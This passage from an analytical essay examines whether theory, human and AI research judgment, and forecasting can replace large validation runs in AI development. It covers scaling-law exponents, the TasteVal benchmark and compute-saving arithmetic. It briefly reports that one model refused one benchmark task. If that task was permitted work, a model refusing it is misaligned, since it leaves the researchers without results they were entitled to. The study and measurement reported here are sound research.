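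The LSTM's exponent was clearly lower than the transformer's on the same text, and a theory in which data alone sets the exponent cannot explain that difference. Unless poor tuning explains the whole gap, the theory must be revised to include architectures that fail to exploit structure in the data that others can use, along with a way to predict which architectures those are.

Another reason for doubt comes from recent work, mentioned in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026), in which power laws appeared even though the training data, such as random walks on a graph, had no power-law structure. Simon and colleagues also conclude that no existing framework can reliably predict the exponents from the data and architecture in realistic settings.

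### Predicting an exponent from the text itself

Cagnetta and colleagues come closest to doing so. They consider a model that is large enough for the amount of text to be its only limit, and derive its exponent from two properties of the text:

1. The next token becomes easier to predict as the model sees more of the preceding text. After n tokens, the uncertainty above its floor falls as n^(−s).
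2. Tokens that are further apart are less related. The correlation between tokens n places apart falls as n^(−r).

In a sample of P tokens, chance alone produces correlations of about P^(−1/2). A model can learn to use a token n places back only if the real correlation n^(−r) stands out from this noise, so its useful context reaches back about P^(1/(2r)) tokens. If the model quickly learns to use everything within that distance, its reducible loss is the uncertainty that remains there:

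$$L(P) - L_\infty \propto \left(P^{1/(2r)}\right)^{-s} = P^{-s/(2r)}$$

For TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by language models, the team measured s as 0.325 and r as 0.88, which gives an exponent of 0.185. Ten times as much text would then make the useful context 3.7 times as long and cut the reducible loss by about 35%. For a collection of Wikipedia articles, the predicted exponent was 0.141. The learning curves of small transformers trained on each collection agreed with both predicted exponents within the margin of error over most of the range tested.

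This explanation is impressive, but it is not quite an advance prediction. There are far too many possible contexts to measure s by counting, so the team estimated it from the losses of the model trained on the most text. One input to the theory therefore came from the largest of the runs whose results it predicts. A smaller run might have been enough, since the estimate stabilized as the dataset grew. It would be worth testing this by using a smaller run to forecast the results of larger ones before seeing them.

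The forecasts are also too imprecise for most decisions. The standard error on the TinyStories exponent is 0.013. Over five orders of magnitude of data, that makes the amount of text needed to reach a given loss uncertain by a factor of about 2.2. For the Wikipedia articles, the factor is almost 8.

It is also unclear whether the mechanism still works at larger scales. The useful context in these experiments was a few tens of tokens, while frontier models train on trillions of tokens and read contexts of 100,000 tokens or more. In the Wikipedia articles, the correlations followed a different slope beyond about 32 tokens, and the team used only the short-range slope. A larger dataset would push the useful context past that point, where the exponent could change.

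In *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis*, Debowski (2025) derives power-law scaling from the fact that a few words are very common and most are rare. The derivation uses a chain of explicit assumptions, and he leaves the values of the exponents to a future theory.

Cagnetta and colleagues close with a conjecture that may be the most useful idea for replacing large runs. They suggest that a broad class of deep networks has the same exponent on any given dataset, and that members of the class differ only in the height of their curves. The theory does not predict those heights, so it cannot be used to tell which of two architectures is better. But if a laboratory knew that both belonged to the class, it could compare them in small runs and trust the result at any scale, without a large run to confirm it.

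For now, researchers have to find out by experiment which models belong to the class. Kernel methods, which learn with a fixed set of features, and shallow networks seem to fall outside it. The LSTM result does not settle whether LSTMs belong, because it concerns compute and this theory concerns data.

### Ranking new ideas

Theory is much better at helping researchers scale up a chosen method than at helping them choose one. Even for optimizers, where theory has had the most success, Simon and colleagues say it is still unclear why Adam and Muon beat plain SGD on language models. They count Muon, SOAP and Shampoo as theoretically motivated, so theory can suggest promising candidates, but researchers still need experiments to find out which work best.

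Often no theory explains why an architectural change helps. The activation function in Gundlach and colleagues' modern transformer comes from a 2020 paper by Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer. He tried several variants, reported that some worked better, and credited their success to "divine benevolence". If theory still cannot explain a small, well-tested improvement after six years, it is unlikely to predict the value of a large, unfamiliar one.

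### Could automated researchers supply the missing theory?

A fairly small field of human researchers produced the record so far, and someone who expects a software-only acceleration could reply that automated researchers would advance theory much faster. Theory suits them because it needs little hardware. The equations of training are fully known, every weight and gradient can be measured, and many useful experiments fit on a few chips.

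Simon and colleagues address a version of this reply. They think AI working alone is unlikely to suddenly solve the theory of deep learning, and they expect breakthroughs to come from human scientists working with AI. They give little argument for this, and how fast the breakthroughs come matters more here than who makes them. They hope their list of open problems, which includes predicting exponents and explaining what makes a good optimizer, will be solved within a decade. A large automated workforce might shorten that considerably, though nobody has a sound basis for saying by how much.

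The reply is strongest where the method already exists. Qiu and colleagues say their procedure takes only a few lines of derivation per optimizer. Automated researchers could work out the scaling rules for every new candidate optimizer before its first large run, which would prevent many of the failures caused by bad settings.

Ranking architectures is harder to speed up by thought alone, because theorists don't yet know which simplifying assumptions hold in large models. For instance, someone has to check whether the useful context keeps growing with data at frontier scale. Researchers could get some of this evidence from existing large models, without new training. For the rest, one well-chosen validation run could test a theory that covers hundreds of ideas, which is a far better use of hardware than a run for each idea.

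Theory can reduce the need for large validation runs only when an idea satisfies the theory's assumptions, and the most valuable ideas may not. Even a well-tested theory of scaling built on LSTMs in 2016 could easily have assumed that the scaling exponent was a fixed property of the text, and would then have been wrong about the transformer.

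## How well people and AI systems predict experimental results

When theory cannot rank two ideas and small runs are too noisy to separate them, a laboratory must rely on its researchers' judgment. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) is a benchmark that measures how well researchers design experiments and interpret the results, but not how well they choose problems. *TastyBench*, an earlier project, compares choosing a problem to picking a mountain, and the other skills to choosing how to climb it. Prediction helps with all of these skills, because a researcher who already knows an experiment's result can use the compute for a different one.

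Researchers can be good at one part of research judgment and bad at another. MiniMax's researchers, for example, chose a sensible problem and correctly interpreted their small attention tests, but those tests hardly covered multi-hop reasoning. Another team might design a good comparison but mistake random variation between runs for a real gain.

In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) separate all of this from implementation, which means writing and running the code for an experiment. They expect AI systems to master implementation first, because it is easier to check whether code works than whether an experiment was worth running. If they are right, there will be a period when code takes almost no effort to produce and progress depends heavily on choosing the right experiments.

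### Large runs set up by intuition

Some researchers skip most of the smaller runs that usually come before a large one. They choose many settings at once by intuition, start a large run and hope it works. People in the field call this a yolo run (from "you only live once").

The best-known example is Reka, a startup that Yi Tay joined after co-leading Google's PaLM 2 model. According to Latent Space's *The 10,000x Yolo Researcher Metagame*, Tay left Google in April 2023 and was short of GPUs until December. Reka released a 21-billion-parameter model in February 2024 and Reka Core in April. Its pretraining team of three to five people had little choice but to do yolo runs on that schedule. Jason Wei, a frequent co-author of Tay's, had described OpenAI researchers who worked the same way.

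Reka's models show that experienced people can find a good recipe with few tests. But Tay had already worked on very large models at Google, so some of his intuition came from earlier large runs. Startups whose yolo runs failed are also less likely to be interviewed on podcasts. And although a yolo run saves the compute that smaller test runs would have used, it is itself a large run, and the team still has to train the model to learn whether the recipe works.

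In *Life lessons from reinforcement learning*, Wei suggests that another researcher might do yolo runs more successfully than he does because that researcher built the codebase. Some of what looks like general intuition may therefore be detailed knowledge of one training system. An AI agent might acquire that knowledge quickly by reading all of a laboratory's code and experiment logs, but the knowledge would be less useful for judging an unfamiliar method.

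In *Ablations are really important* (2023), Wei says good researchers usually run ablations, but most don't publish the intermediate steps. That makes judgment harder to learn from the literature, which contains many more successes than failures.

Top AI researchers' salaries don't directly measure the value of their judgment, because a company may also pay for what a researcher knows about a competitor's methods. Epoch AI's *Economics of superstar AI researchers* gives rough figures of $50,000 a year for a postdoc and over $30 million for the most sought-after people. It considers excellent taste or a knack for yolo runs as possible reasons for the gap, but calls it naive to explain the whole gap by superior ability.

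Forethought reports that Lifland and Kokotajlo surveyed eight AI researchers on how much faster AI progress would be if everyone at a company were as good as its best employee instead of its median one. The median guess was six times faster.

The 6x figure doesn't measure how much compute good judgment saves, because some of the speed-up could come from the best employees writing code faster, finding bugs sooner and managing projects better. It is also a guess by eight people about a hypothetical company. Measuring the compute saved would require giving different researchers the same problem and the same hardware.

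### How TasteVal measures judgment

Each of TasteVal's eight tasks gives a researcher, human or AI, an open-ended problem and a single Nvidia H100 chip. The researcher tries to get the best possible score in 120 hours and can use the chip for 40 of them. The tasks include selecting pretraining data, pretraining language models, fine-tuning, and making models resist adversarial prompts.

Jaffe and Sherburn keep the tasks secret so that AI developers cannot train on them, but they published one they didn't use. In that task, the researcher selects 500 million tokens from about 5 billion in a pool of raw web text in nine languages, to train a model with 33.5 million parameters. The score is the model's average loss across the languages. The pool contains 1.47 billion tokens of Chinese but only 12 million of Zulu, so the researcher has to decide how strictly to filter the plentiful languages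 and how often to repeat the scarce ones.

The researcher describes each experiment in words, and a separate agent, always Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs all the code and reports the results. Other AI systems check that the researcher doesn't leave research decisions to the coding agent and that the coding agent doesn't offer research advice. The researcher sees scores on a validation set, while the final result comes from a hidden test set. This division doesn't seem to hurt models' performance, since Opus 4.8 did about as well when it directed the coding agent as when it wrote and ran its own code.

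Jaffe and Sherburn hired 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They paid each expert to read the relevant literature for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. At least two experts attempted each task, without AI help in designing or interpreting experiments, and they used the best attempt as the human baseline.

The compute multiplier compares how long two runs take to reach the weaker one's final score. If an expert's best result took the full 40 hours and a model passed that score after 20, the model's multiplier is 2x. Each researcher has one chip and runs one experiment at a time, so the model needs half the time on the same hardware. In a laboratory that runs hundreds of experiments at once, the model might not manage with half as many chips, because extra chips add experiments to each round but don't add rounds to learn from.

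A separate measure, the performance multiplier, compares final scores regardless of speed. It is 0 for a deliberately weak solution and 1 for the best expert's result.

| Researcher | Compute multiplier | 95% interval | Performance multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.03x | 0.01–0.08 | 0.22x |
| GPT-5 | 0.12x | 0.06–0.21 | 0.53x |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28x | 0.16–0.54 | 0.70x |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84x | 0.45–1.78 | 1.01x |
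| Best human expert on each task | 1.00x | | 1.00x |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60x | 0.77–3.02 | 1.13x |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72x | 0.75–3.70 | 1.09x |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30x | 1.15–4.37 | 1.14x |

Jaffe and Sherburn tested 20 models, with six attempts per task. Only Opus 5.5 beat the experts by more than the margin of error in this table. Its runs cost $282 on average, including the chip, compared with $9,123 for a human expert. The comparison somewhat disadvantages the models, since it sets their average attempt against the best human attempt.

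The 2.3x figure is uncertain, mainly because there are only eight tasks and a model's multiplier can differ between them by orders of magnitude. Opus 5.5 refused one task, so its score covers seven. The figure is also partly indirect, because a direct comparison with experts can measure how soon a model passes their best score but not how far it goes beyond it. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore compared the newest models with an earlier one, Opus 5.0, and converted the results into human units. The conversion rate between two reference points varied up to ninefold across tasks.

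### Why two trends differ

Before December 2025, the compute multiplier of the best models doubled every 14.0 months. Since then it has doubled every 3.0 months, with a 95% interval of 1.7 to 5.0 months. Final scores show no clear acceleration and have doubled every 14.6 months since 2023. The difference matters because forecasters can use the faster rate in models of AI progress, as Jaffe and Sherburn do to illustrate its effect.

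In the table, the performance multiplier roughly tripled from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, and the compute multiplier rose about tenfold. From GPT-5.2 to Opus 5.5, the performance multiplier grew only 1.6-fold, but the compute multiplier still rose about eightfold. The trends probably differ because of diminishing returns. An expert's last hours on a task add little to the score, so a model that finishes slightly ahead passed the expert's final score much earlier.

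The saving in compute is real, but the faster trend covers less than a year and doesn't mean that the models' best results are improving faster. Jaffe and Sherburn tried many variations of the analysis, including comparing every model directly with the experts, and the typical estimate of the recent doubling time stayed between 2.5 and 3.0 months. So the result doesn't depend much on how they calculated it, though it could still depend on the choice of tasks.

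### What the models do well and badly

Newer models keep improving their solutions for longer. Fable 5.1 improved its solution after the first 30 hours of chip time in 43% of its runs, compared with 21% for GPT-5. Older models such as o1 often kept their first working solution and only adjusted its hyperparameters.

The experts were better than Fable 5.1 at deciding whether a result was significant. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest humans first measured how much scores varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. It also tended to bundle several training runs into one experiment, while humans usually changed one thing at a time. These habits do little harm when the next test takes an hour, but a laboratory that mistook noise for a gain could waste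 a validation run on it.

Models got better results mostly by combining known ideas. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI system search the literature and sort 540 of the models' final submissions into four classes:

- Tuned submissions follow an existing recipe.
- Composed submissions combine published components in a new way.
- Modified submissions change the structure of at least one component.
- Invented submissions contain a component that does not exist in the literature.

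Most submissions from runs with multipliers below 0.5x were tuned, and most from runs above that were composed. None of the 540 counted as invented, and neither did any of about 1,600 individual experiments from the best runs.

The human experts invented nothing either. Of their submissions, 20% were tuned, 72% composed and 8% modified. The AI systems' results therefore may not show a lack of originality, since forty hours on one chip may be too little to make invention worthwhile. Either way, the benchmark measures skill with known methods, which has little to do with judging something as unfamiliar as the transformer was in 2017.

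### When nobody supplies the score

In the main test, the researcher can check its progress against a score that closely matches the final one, which is rarely possible in real projects. For four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the metric and told the researcher only that one existed. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12x to 0.54x, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14x to 0.057x.

With four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The human baseline comes from the easier version, in which experts could see their scores, so the models might compare better with experts who couldn't. Without scores, both models usually built their own tests. Opus 5.0 often used public datasets that it thought would resemble the hidden data, while Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its training data, and results on that part often predicted the final score poorly.

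A laboratory working with small models has a similar problem. It cannot see how an idea performs at full size, so it has to design a smaller test that predicts the full-size result. MiniMax's early benchmarks failed to do this. If the drop in TasteVal is real, a researcher's multiplier on tasks with a visible score overstates how much it would help with validation runs.

### Trading thought for chip time

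TasteVal limits chip time but not how much a model reasons, so it gives some evidence on whether reasoning can replace experiments. Opus 5.0 had a compute multiplier of 0.58x at its lowest reasoning setting, 0.97x at the medium setting and 1.29x at the highest. By these figures, moving from the lowest setting to the highest helped as much as more than doubling the chip time.

Jaffe and Sherburn then made the model keep thinking between experiments until it had produced 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. On the six tasks used for this comparison, the multiplier rose by a further factor of 1.38 and the total cost rose by 53%. The 95% interval for the gain runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so there may have been no real gain. The model did search the literature more widely, often write down numerical predictions before an experiment, and set conditions for stopping one early.

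### Predicting a score before the run

Jaffe and Sherburn also tested prediction by itself, asking models to predict the validation scores of 1,173 experiments from 120 of the human and AI runs on four tasks. For each experiment, the models received a description of the task and the experiment, plus the earlier experiments in the same run and their scores.

To compare errors across tasks, the team divided each error by the average change between consecutive scores earlier in the run. If scores had changed by 0.02 on average and a prediction was off by 0.01, the scaled error was 0.5. The team capped scaled errors at 2 so that a few very bad predictions would not dominate the average.

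Predicting a repeat of the last score gave an average error of 0.608, and predicting a repeat of the best score so far gave 0.561. Even a perfect forecaster would make some errors, because identical experiments can give different results. The team reran 24 experiments nine times each and estimated this minimum error, the noise floor, at 0.211. The best models have closed about half the gap between the error from repeating the last score and the noise floor, which puts their error near 0.41. The real floor is probably a little higher, because the estimate leaves out variation in how the coding agent implements the same description.

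Prediction error has fallen by about 0.05 a year since GPT-4 Turbo. If the trend continues, models will close 90% of the gap around October 2030. This is much slower than a compute multiplier that doubles every three months, although the two measures have different units. Much of the recent gain in compute efficiency may therefore have come from proposing better experiments rather than from predicting their results. But moderately accurate predictions can still save a lot of compute if they rule out the worst ideas.

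The models also had a lot of help in these tests, because each prediction came after at least two scored experiments on the same problem, often with only small differences between them. A model can do quite well by extrapolating from the kinds of change that have worked so far. That is useful in the middle of a project, but a laboratory considering an unfamiliar architecture has no such results to extrapolate from.

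### Predicting changes to a simple baseline

*Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) tested models that had much less history to draw on. The team started with mediocre solutions to eight tasks from past Kaggle machine learning competitions, such as identifying dog breeds or estimating taxi fares. Three AI models proposed and implemented 288 changes. Five models then predicted the new score from the task, the current code and score, and the proposed change. After removing failed runs and unusable predictions, the team analysed 269 changes.

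The team expressed each change in standard deviations (σ) of the results on the same task, then fitted a line to each model's predicted changes as a function of the real changes. R² is the share of variation in the predictions that the line explains. A slope of 1 would mean predicted changes were as large as real ones. The last column below is R² divided by the slope, which gives the average real change when a model predicts a change of 1σ.

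| Model | Correct direction | R² | Slope | Average real change for a predicted 1σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 82% | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.80σ |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 78% | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.72σ |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76% | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.68σ |
| GLM-5.3 | 72% | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.72σ |
| Kimi K3 | 69% | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.62σ |

Bansal and colleagues correctly conclude from the slopes that every model underestimates large changes, but a perfectly calibrated forecaster with incomplete information would also underestimate them. It would have to average over what it doesn't know, so its predictions would vary less than the real results, and its slope would equal its R².

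All five slopes are higher than that. A laboratory choosing which experiments to run also needs to know what result usually follows a given prediction, and by that measure the models overestimate improvements. When Opus 5.5 predicts an improvement of 1σ, the laboratory should expect about 0.8σ.

Accuracy varied widely between tasks. Opus 5.5's predictions had an R² of 0.94 for detecting toxic comments but 0.39 for dog breeds, and GPT-6 Astra's ranged from 0.81 on one task to 0.02 on another. A laboratory could not assume that a model with good judgment about one kind of problem would have good judgment about another.

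The 82% may also overstate how well results can be predicted in practice. To balance good and bad results, the team spent half of its requests asking for plausible ideas that would worsen the score. Many ideas had the opposite effect from the one intended. But researchers normally choose among ideas that somebody expects to help, and telling those apart is probably harder. Most ideas also had small effects, whose direction may depend on chance.

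More reasoning improved the predictions of the three strongest models, as it did in TasteVal. Opus 5.5's R² rose from 0.35 at its lowest reasoning setting to 0.49 at its highest. Under a simple statistical model, an R² of 0.49 means that its top-ranked idea would deliver about 70% of the gain of the best available idea. Bansal and colleagues conclude that predictions can help decide which experiments to run first but cannot replace them.

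### Learning to pick the better idea

Other teams have trained models specifically to predict results. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, collected pairs of methods from conference papers, for example two ways to make a chatbot break its rules. (This is a different Wen from the one who led the optimizer comparison.) Given descriptions of both methods, a model had to predict which one scored better on most of the paper's benchmarks. The team trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs and gave it access to related papers published before June 2024, then tested the system on 1,585 pairs that each included at least one later method.

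The trained system was right 77% of the time, while GPT-4.1 without the training scored about 52%. The team asked every question twice, with the order of the ideas reversed, and counted the answer as wrong unless the model chose the same idea both times. Random guessing would score 25% under this rule, so a score near 50% may reflect some skill, although the team says that untrained models do no better than random guessing.

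The evidence that the system predicts better than people is weaker than the headline percentages make it seem. On 45 difficult pairs about language models, the system got 29 right (64.4%), while the majority vote of five experts got 22 right (48.9%). With so few pairs, the experts' true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 34% to 63%. The experts also spent only about nine minutes on each judgment. Picking the best expert for each topic after the fact raised the human score to 60.0%. It is still striking that five specialists together did no better than a coin toss, but this doesn't show how well they would predict the results of a project they had worked on for months.

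Both methods in a pair came from the same paper. Authors rarely publish a new method that loses to the old ones, so a system could score well by recognising which method the paper was promoting. Wen and colleagues checked for this shortcut and found that accuracy hardly depended on whether the newer idea won. They also tested the system on 35 unpublished ideas. It could not have seen those results, and no author had selected the winners for publication. Its accuracy was 63.6%, which is probably closer to what a laboratory could expect.

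In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) showed that a much smaller model can learn the task. They built 11,488 pairs from public leaderboards and trained Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. It reached 77.1% accuracy, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5 without special training. A version trained to explain its reasoning reached 71.35%. The paper gives different scores in different places for the small model before training, between 20% and 30%. Guessing would score 50%, so the team probably counted inconsistent answers as wrong.

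Two entries in the leaderboard data can come from different papers, with different model sizes, training data and amounts of tuning, so a model might learn to spot the method that had more resources instead of the better idea. To avoid this, Wen's team took both methods in each pair from the same paper. Mule and colleagues also placed ideas from the same years in the training and test sets, so their main result does not test prediction of later research. They built a separate test from newer results in other fields and report that some of the skill carried over.

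These two projects suggest that judgment comes partly from having seen many results, and that a model can learn it from records. Laboratories have better records than the public does, including the failures that most researchers leave out of their papers. A model trained on a laboratory's complete experiment log might predict that laboratory's small experiments much more accurately than any model tested so far.

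### From one scale to another

None of these studies tests whether a researcher can predict which improvements will survive a large increase in compute. The experiments in one TasteVal attempt use about 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in total (40 hours on an H100 at 40% of its peak speed), which is about a fifty-thousandth of Beam's final training compute. The Kaggle tasks require a score at the problem's current size, and most of the published comparisons cover methods that somebody had already tested at the scale in question.

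Predicting the result of a validation run may also take a different skill from the one used in TasteVal. A researcher in TasteVal typically runs 20 to 50 experiments and can correct a bad guess an hour later. Before a validation run, a researcher has to judge how results from small models will change at larger scale, and finds out only after using the compute. Someone could be excellent at improving a 30-million-parameter model without knowing which improvements depend on its size.

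AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* were unsure how far many small experiments could replace large ones. Some thought automated researchers could get much more from each experiment by catching subtle bugs and stopping failed runs early, while others expected little gain from this. They expected larger gains for small experiments, where most of the effort goes into writing the code.

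AI agents can now produce candidate improvements quickly. *The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) reports that agents set up by Andrej Karpathy ran 700 experiments in two days, an average of one every four minutes. But when an agent tries hundreds of changes against the same score, some will work by luck or only for the model it is using. The number of experiments is therefore a poor guide to how many improvements a laboratory could use in a larger model.

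A team could test judgment across scale directly with little compute. It could try 25 new changes at 10¹⁸ FLOP, ask people and AI systems which ones would still help at 10²⁰, and then run all 25 at the larger scale. With 25 results, a forecaster who is right 70% of the time would score about two standard errors above chance. The 25 large runs and one baseline would use less than a thousandth of Beam's training compute. Because single runs at that scale are noisy, the team would have to repeat many of them, but even ten repeats of each would use less than a hundredth of Beam's compute.

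A coin toss would be too easy to beat, so a forecaster should also have to beat a scaling-law fit and the simple rule that whatever helps at 10¹⁸ FLOP will help at 10²⁰. If that rule is right for 22 of the 25 changes, a forecaster can beat it only on the other three, and the team would need many more changes to measure good judgment. The changes would also have to be unpublished, since a model may have been trained on the results for Muon or mixture-of-experts.

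Training a model to make these forecasts is harder than testing one. Wen's team had thousands of examples, each inexpensive because other people had already run the experiments. Each example of how an idea performs near frontier scale requires a very large run, so even the biggest laboratories probably have too few to train a model this way. They could instead train it on jumps between smaller scales, but they would then have to trust that its judgment carries over to larger scales, which is the same uncertainty they face with the improvements themselves.

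## How much compute better prediction saves

A laboratory can save a lot of compute by using an imperfect forecaster, human or automated, to choose which ideas to test in large runs. It would need a far better forecaster to skip those tests altogether. The examples below use illustrative numbers because laboratories rarely publish how many of their ideas fail at scale.

### Filtering ideas before the test

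Suppose a laboratory has 100 ideas that worked in small experiments, and 10 of them would still work at scale. Testing them all takes 100 large runs, or 10 per success. If a forecaster recommends 80% of the good ideas and 20% of the bad ones, the laboratory tests 8 good ideas and 18 bad ones. That is 3.25 runs per success, about a third as many as before.

If a share b of the ideas is good, and the forecaster recommends a share s of the good ones and a share f of the bad ones, then

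$$\text{runs per success} = 1 + \frac{1-b}{b}\cdot\frac{f}{s}$$

The 1 counts the successful run, which is needed even with a perfect forecaster. The largest possible saving is therefore a factor of 1/b, or tenfold in this example. The table shows the saving at three base rates for two forecasters that each recommend 80% of the good ideas.

| Share of ideas that hold at scale | Largest possible saving | Saving if the forecaster recommends 20% of bad ideas | Saving if it recommends 2% |
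|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2x | 1.6x | 1.95x |
| 10% | 10x | 3.1x | 8.2x |
| 1% | 100x | 3.9x | 29x |

When good ideas are rare, the saving can't exceed s/f, which is 4x for the weaker forecaster and 40x for the stronger one. A laboratory that tests ideas unlikely to work therefore needs a forecaster that is very good at rejecting bad ones. Wen and colleagues measured 63.6% accuracy on pairs of unpublished ideas. If that accuracy applied equally to good and bad ideas, the saving would be only 1.6x when 10% of ideas are good.

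Two of the 74 ideas that the forecaster in the first example rejects are good. Testing all 74 would take 37 runs per good idea, so the laboratory would do better to filter a new batch unless one of the two is as valuable as the transformer was. At 3.25 runs per success, 100 large runs would confirm about 31 good ideas, but the laboratory would need about 385 candidates to choose from, which automated researchers could supply.

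It is also hard to find out how many good ideas a forecaster rejects. *rTaste* (2026) notes that some automated research systems run only the best-supported hypotheses in full, and so never test their predictions about the rest at full scale. A laboratory could test some rejected ideas at random, but ten full-scale runs would have only a one-in-four chance of including either of the two good ones. The laboratory would therefore have to do most of this checking on smaller models.

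### Adopting ideas without testing them

Of the 26 ideas that the forecaster recommends, 8 are good, so the laboratory can be 31% confident in each. Suppose it skips the tests and puts eight of the recommended ideas into its final run. If the ideas succeed or fail independently, the chance that all eight work is 0.31⁸, less than one in ten thousand. With 95% confidence in each idea, the chance would be about 66%. To raise it to 90%, the laboratory would need almost 99% confidence in each.

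Even a standard of 95% good ideas among those recommended is hard to meet when only one idea in ten is good. To meet it, a forecaster that recommends 80% of the good ideas could recommend only about one in 214 of the bad ones, compared with one in five before. So a forecaster that is already useful for filtering might have to cut its false recommendations by a factor of 43 before it could replace the tests.

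The eight ideas don't always all have to hold, because some failures do little harm. Suppose each good idea makes training 1.2 times as efficient and each bad one makes it 0.9 times as efficient. With 31% confidence in each, adding eight untested ideas would make the new recipe about 0.87 times as efficient as the old one, averaged on a log scale. The laboratory would break even at 37% confidence. The danger comes from ideas that ruin the run. If one bad idea in twenty does so, the risk of losing the run with eight ideas is one in four at 31% confidence and 2% at 95% confidence.

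All of this assumes the forecaster's errors are independent. If the eight ideas rely on the same mistaken assumption about large models, they will fail together. With 95% confidence in each idea and perfectly correlated errors, all eight hold 95% of the time and all eight fail the other 5%. If the errors were independent, the eight ideas would almost never all fail.

Correlated errors also make second opinions less useful. Suppose two forecasters each recommend 80% of the good ideas and 20% of the bad ones, and the laboratory tests only what both recommend. If their errors are independent, about 6.4 good ideas and 3.6 bad ones out of every 100 ideas are tested, which is about 1.6 runs per success. If they make the same errors, the second forecaster adds nothing and the laboratory still needs 3.25 runs per success. A thousand copies of one AI model may therefore judge ideas little better than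 a single copy. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) raises a related concern, that an initial framing could shape every later proposal an automated scientist makes.

Good ideas can also conflict. Eight ideas form 28 pairs, and if 1% of pairs conflict, the chance of at least one conflict is about 25%. Separate validation runs would not reveal such a conflict, so a laboratory has to train with its changes combined at some point anyway. The combined gain would probably also be smaller than the product of the separate gains, as it was for the transformer's components.

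### Getting more from each run

The limit of one run per success assumes that every test is a complete large run and that each run tests a single idea. Laboratories can relax both assumptions.

Researchers can also use better prediction to stop bad runs early. If the laboratory in the first example could recognise a failure after 20% of training, testing all 100 ideas would use as much compute as 28 full runs, or 2.8 per success. That is slightly less than with filtering alone. Combining filtering with early stopping would reduce the compute to 1.45 full runs per success.

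*AutoResearch-RL* (2026) describes an automated research loop that fits a power law to the current run's loss every 30 seconds and stops the run if the predicted final loss is too far above the best one so far. In *Scaling with Collapse*, Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give a better basis for such predictions in language models. They trained models of different sizes with the same ratio of tokens to parameters, the same learning-rate schedule and matching optimizer settings. When they divided each loss curve by its final value, the curves had nearly the same shape. A team can therefore learn the shape from small runs and use it to predict the final loss of a partly finished large run.

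Early stopping is less safe for comparing unfamiliar methods, because their loss curves may cross late in training, as those of competing optimizers do. In *Predicting Deep Neural Network Training Outcomes from Early Training Telemetry*, Naik, Nguyen and Singh (2026) predicted the results of small image models from the first few passes through the data. They recommend using such predictions to help allocate compute, but do not think the predictions justify stopping runs automatically.

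The experiment ladder uses even less compute to remove weak ideas if only the best ideas move up to the next rung. *Efficient Hyperparameter Search for Non-Stationary Model Training* (2025) describes a similar procedure within a single scale. It pauses all the runs at set points, drops those with the worst predicted results and continues the rest. Suppose a laboratory tests 100 ideas at a thousandth of full compute, the best 50 at a hundredth, the best 25 at a tenth and the best 12 at full size. This takes as much compute as about 15 full runs, of which the top rung accounts for 12. If eight of the ten good ideas survive, the laboratory uses the compute of about 1.9 full runs per success.

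Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) gives some support for this approach. In the company's experience, a change that hurts a small model can be ruled out for a large one, but one that helps needs further testing. A ladder mostly relies on ruling out changes that hurt small models, though this could discard methods that only start to work at scale, such as reinforcement learning on reasoning.

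The playbook also shows that small tests can guide a full training run. While developing SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, the team ran more than 100 ablations, which used 115,200 GPU-hours in total. The main run used 276,480, so the average ablation used at most about 0.4% as much compute. Some ablations trained the full-size model, but on 100 billion tokens instead of 11 trillion. However, the team started from a well-tested design and the target model was small, so these results are weak evidence about untried ideas near the frontier.

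Testing several ideas in one run works best when most of them are good. Suppose one bad idea is enough to make a bundle visibly fail, and the lab tests the ideas separately only if that happens. With eight ideas that each have a 95% chance of being good, the lab needs 3.7 runs on average, well under one run per success. At 31%, the bundle nearly always fails, and the lab needs nine runs, one for the bundle and eight for the separate tests. Bundling takes fewer runs on average than separate testing only when each idea's chance is above about 77%. It is therefore most useful for the larger tests in a series, after smaller ones have removed most of the bad ideas.

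Hugging Face advises changing one thing at a time, because it is hard to tell which change helped when several are tested together. A balanced design can largely avoid this problem. Testing eight changes separately takes nine runs, including the baseline, and each change is judged by the difference between two runs. With twelve runs, a team could instead include each change in six runs and each pair of changes in three. Comparing the average of the six runs with a change to the average of the six without it makes the standard error about 2.4 times smaller. This works only if the changes interact weakly, so the team would still have to check the final combination.

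### Using the final run as the test

OpenAI ran large separate tests to prepare for GPT-4.5. Work on the project began about a year before training, according to Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a summary of a discussion among the staff. *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on the same discussion, quotes a team member who mentioned "a number of very large de-risking runs." Timewell reports that the team started from GPT-4's stable configuration and added new elements one by one, to check that each still worked as the scale grew. None of these accounts includes the number of changes that failed, so we can't calculate OpenAI's base rate from them.

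Even after those tests, some testing happened in the final run. Deciphr AI quotes a team member saying that they usually launch with "a lot of unresolved issues" and that some changes made during the run helped more than expected. Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, told Big Technology that the company's foundation models are "all experiments" and that it often stops a run, diagnoses it and restarts it.

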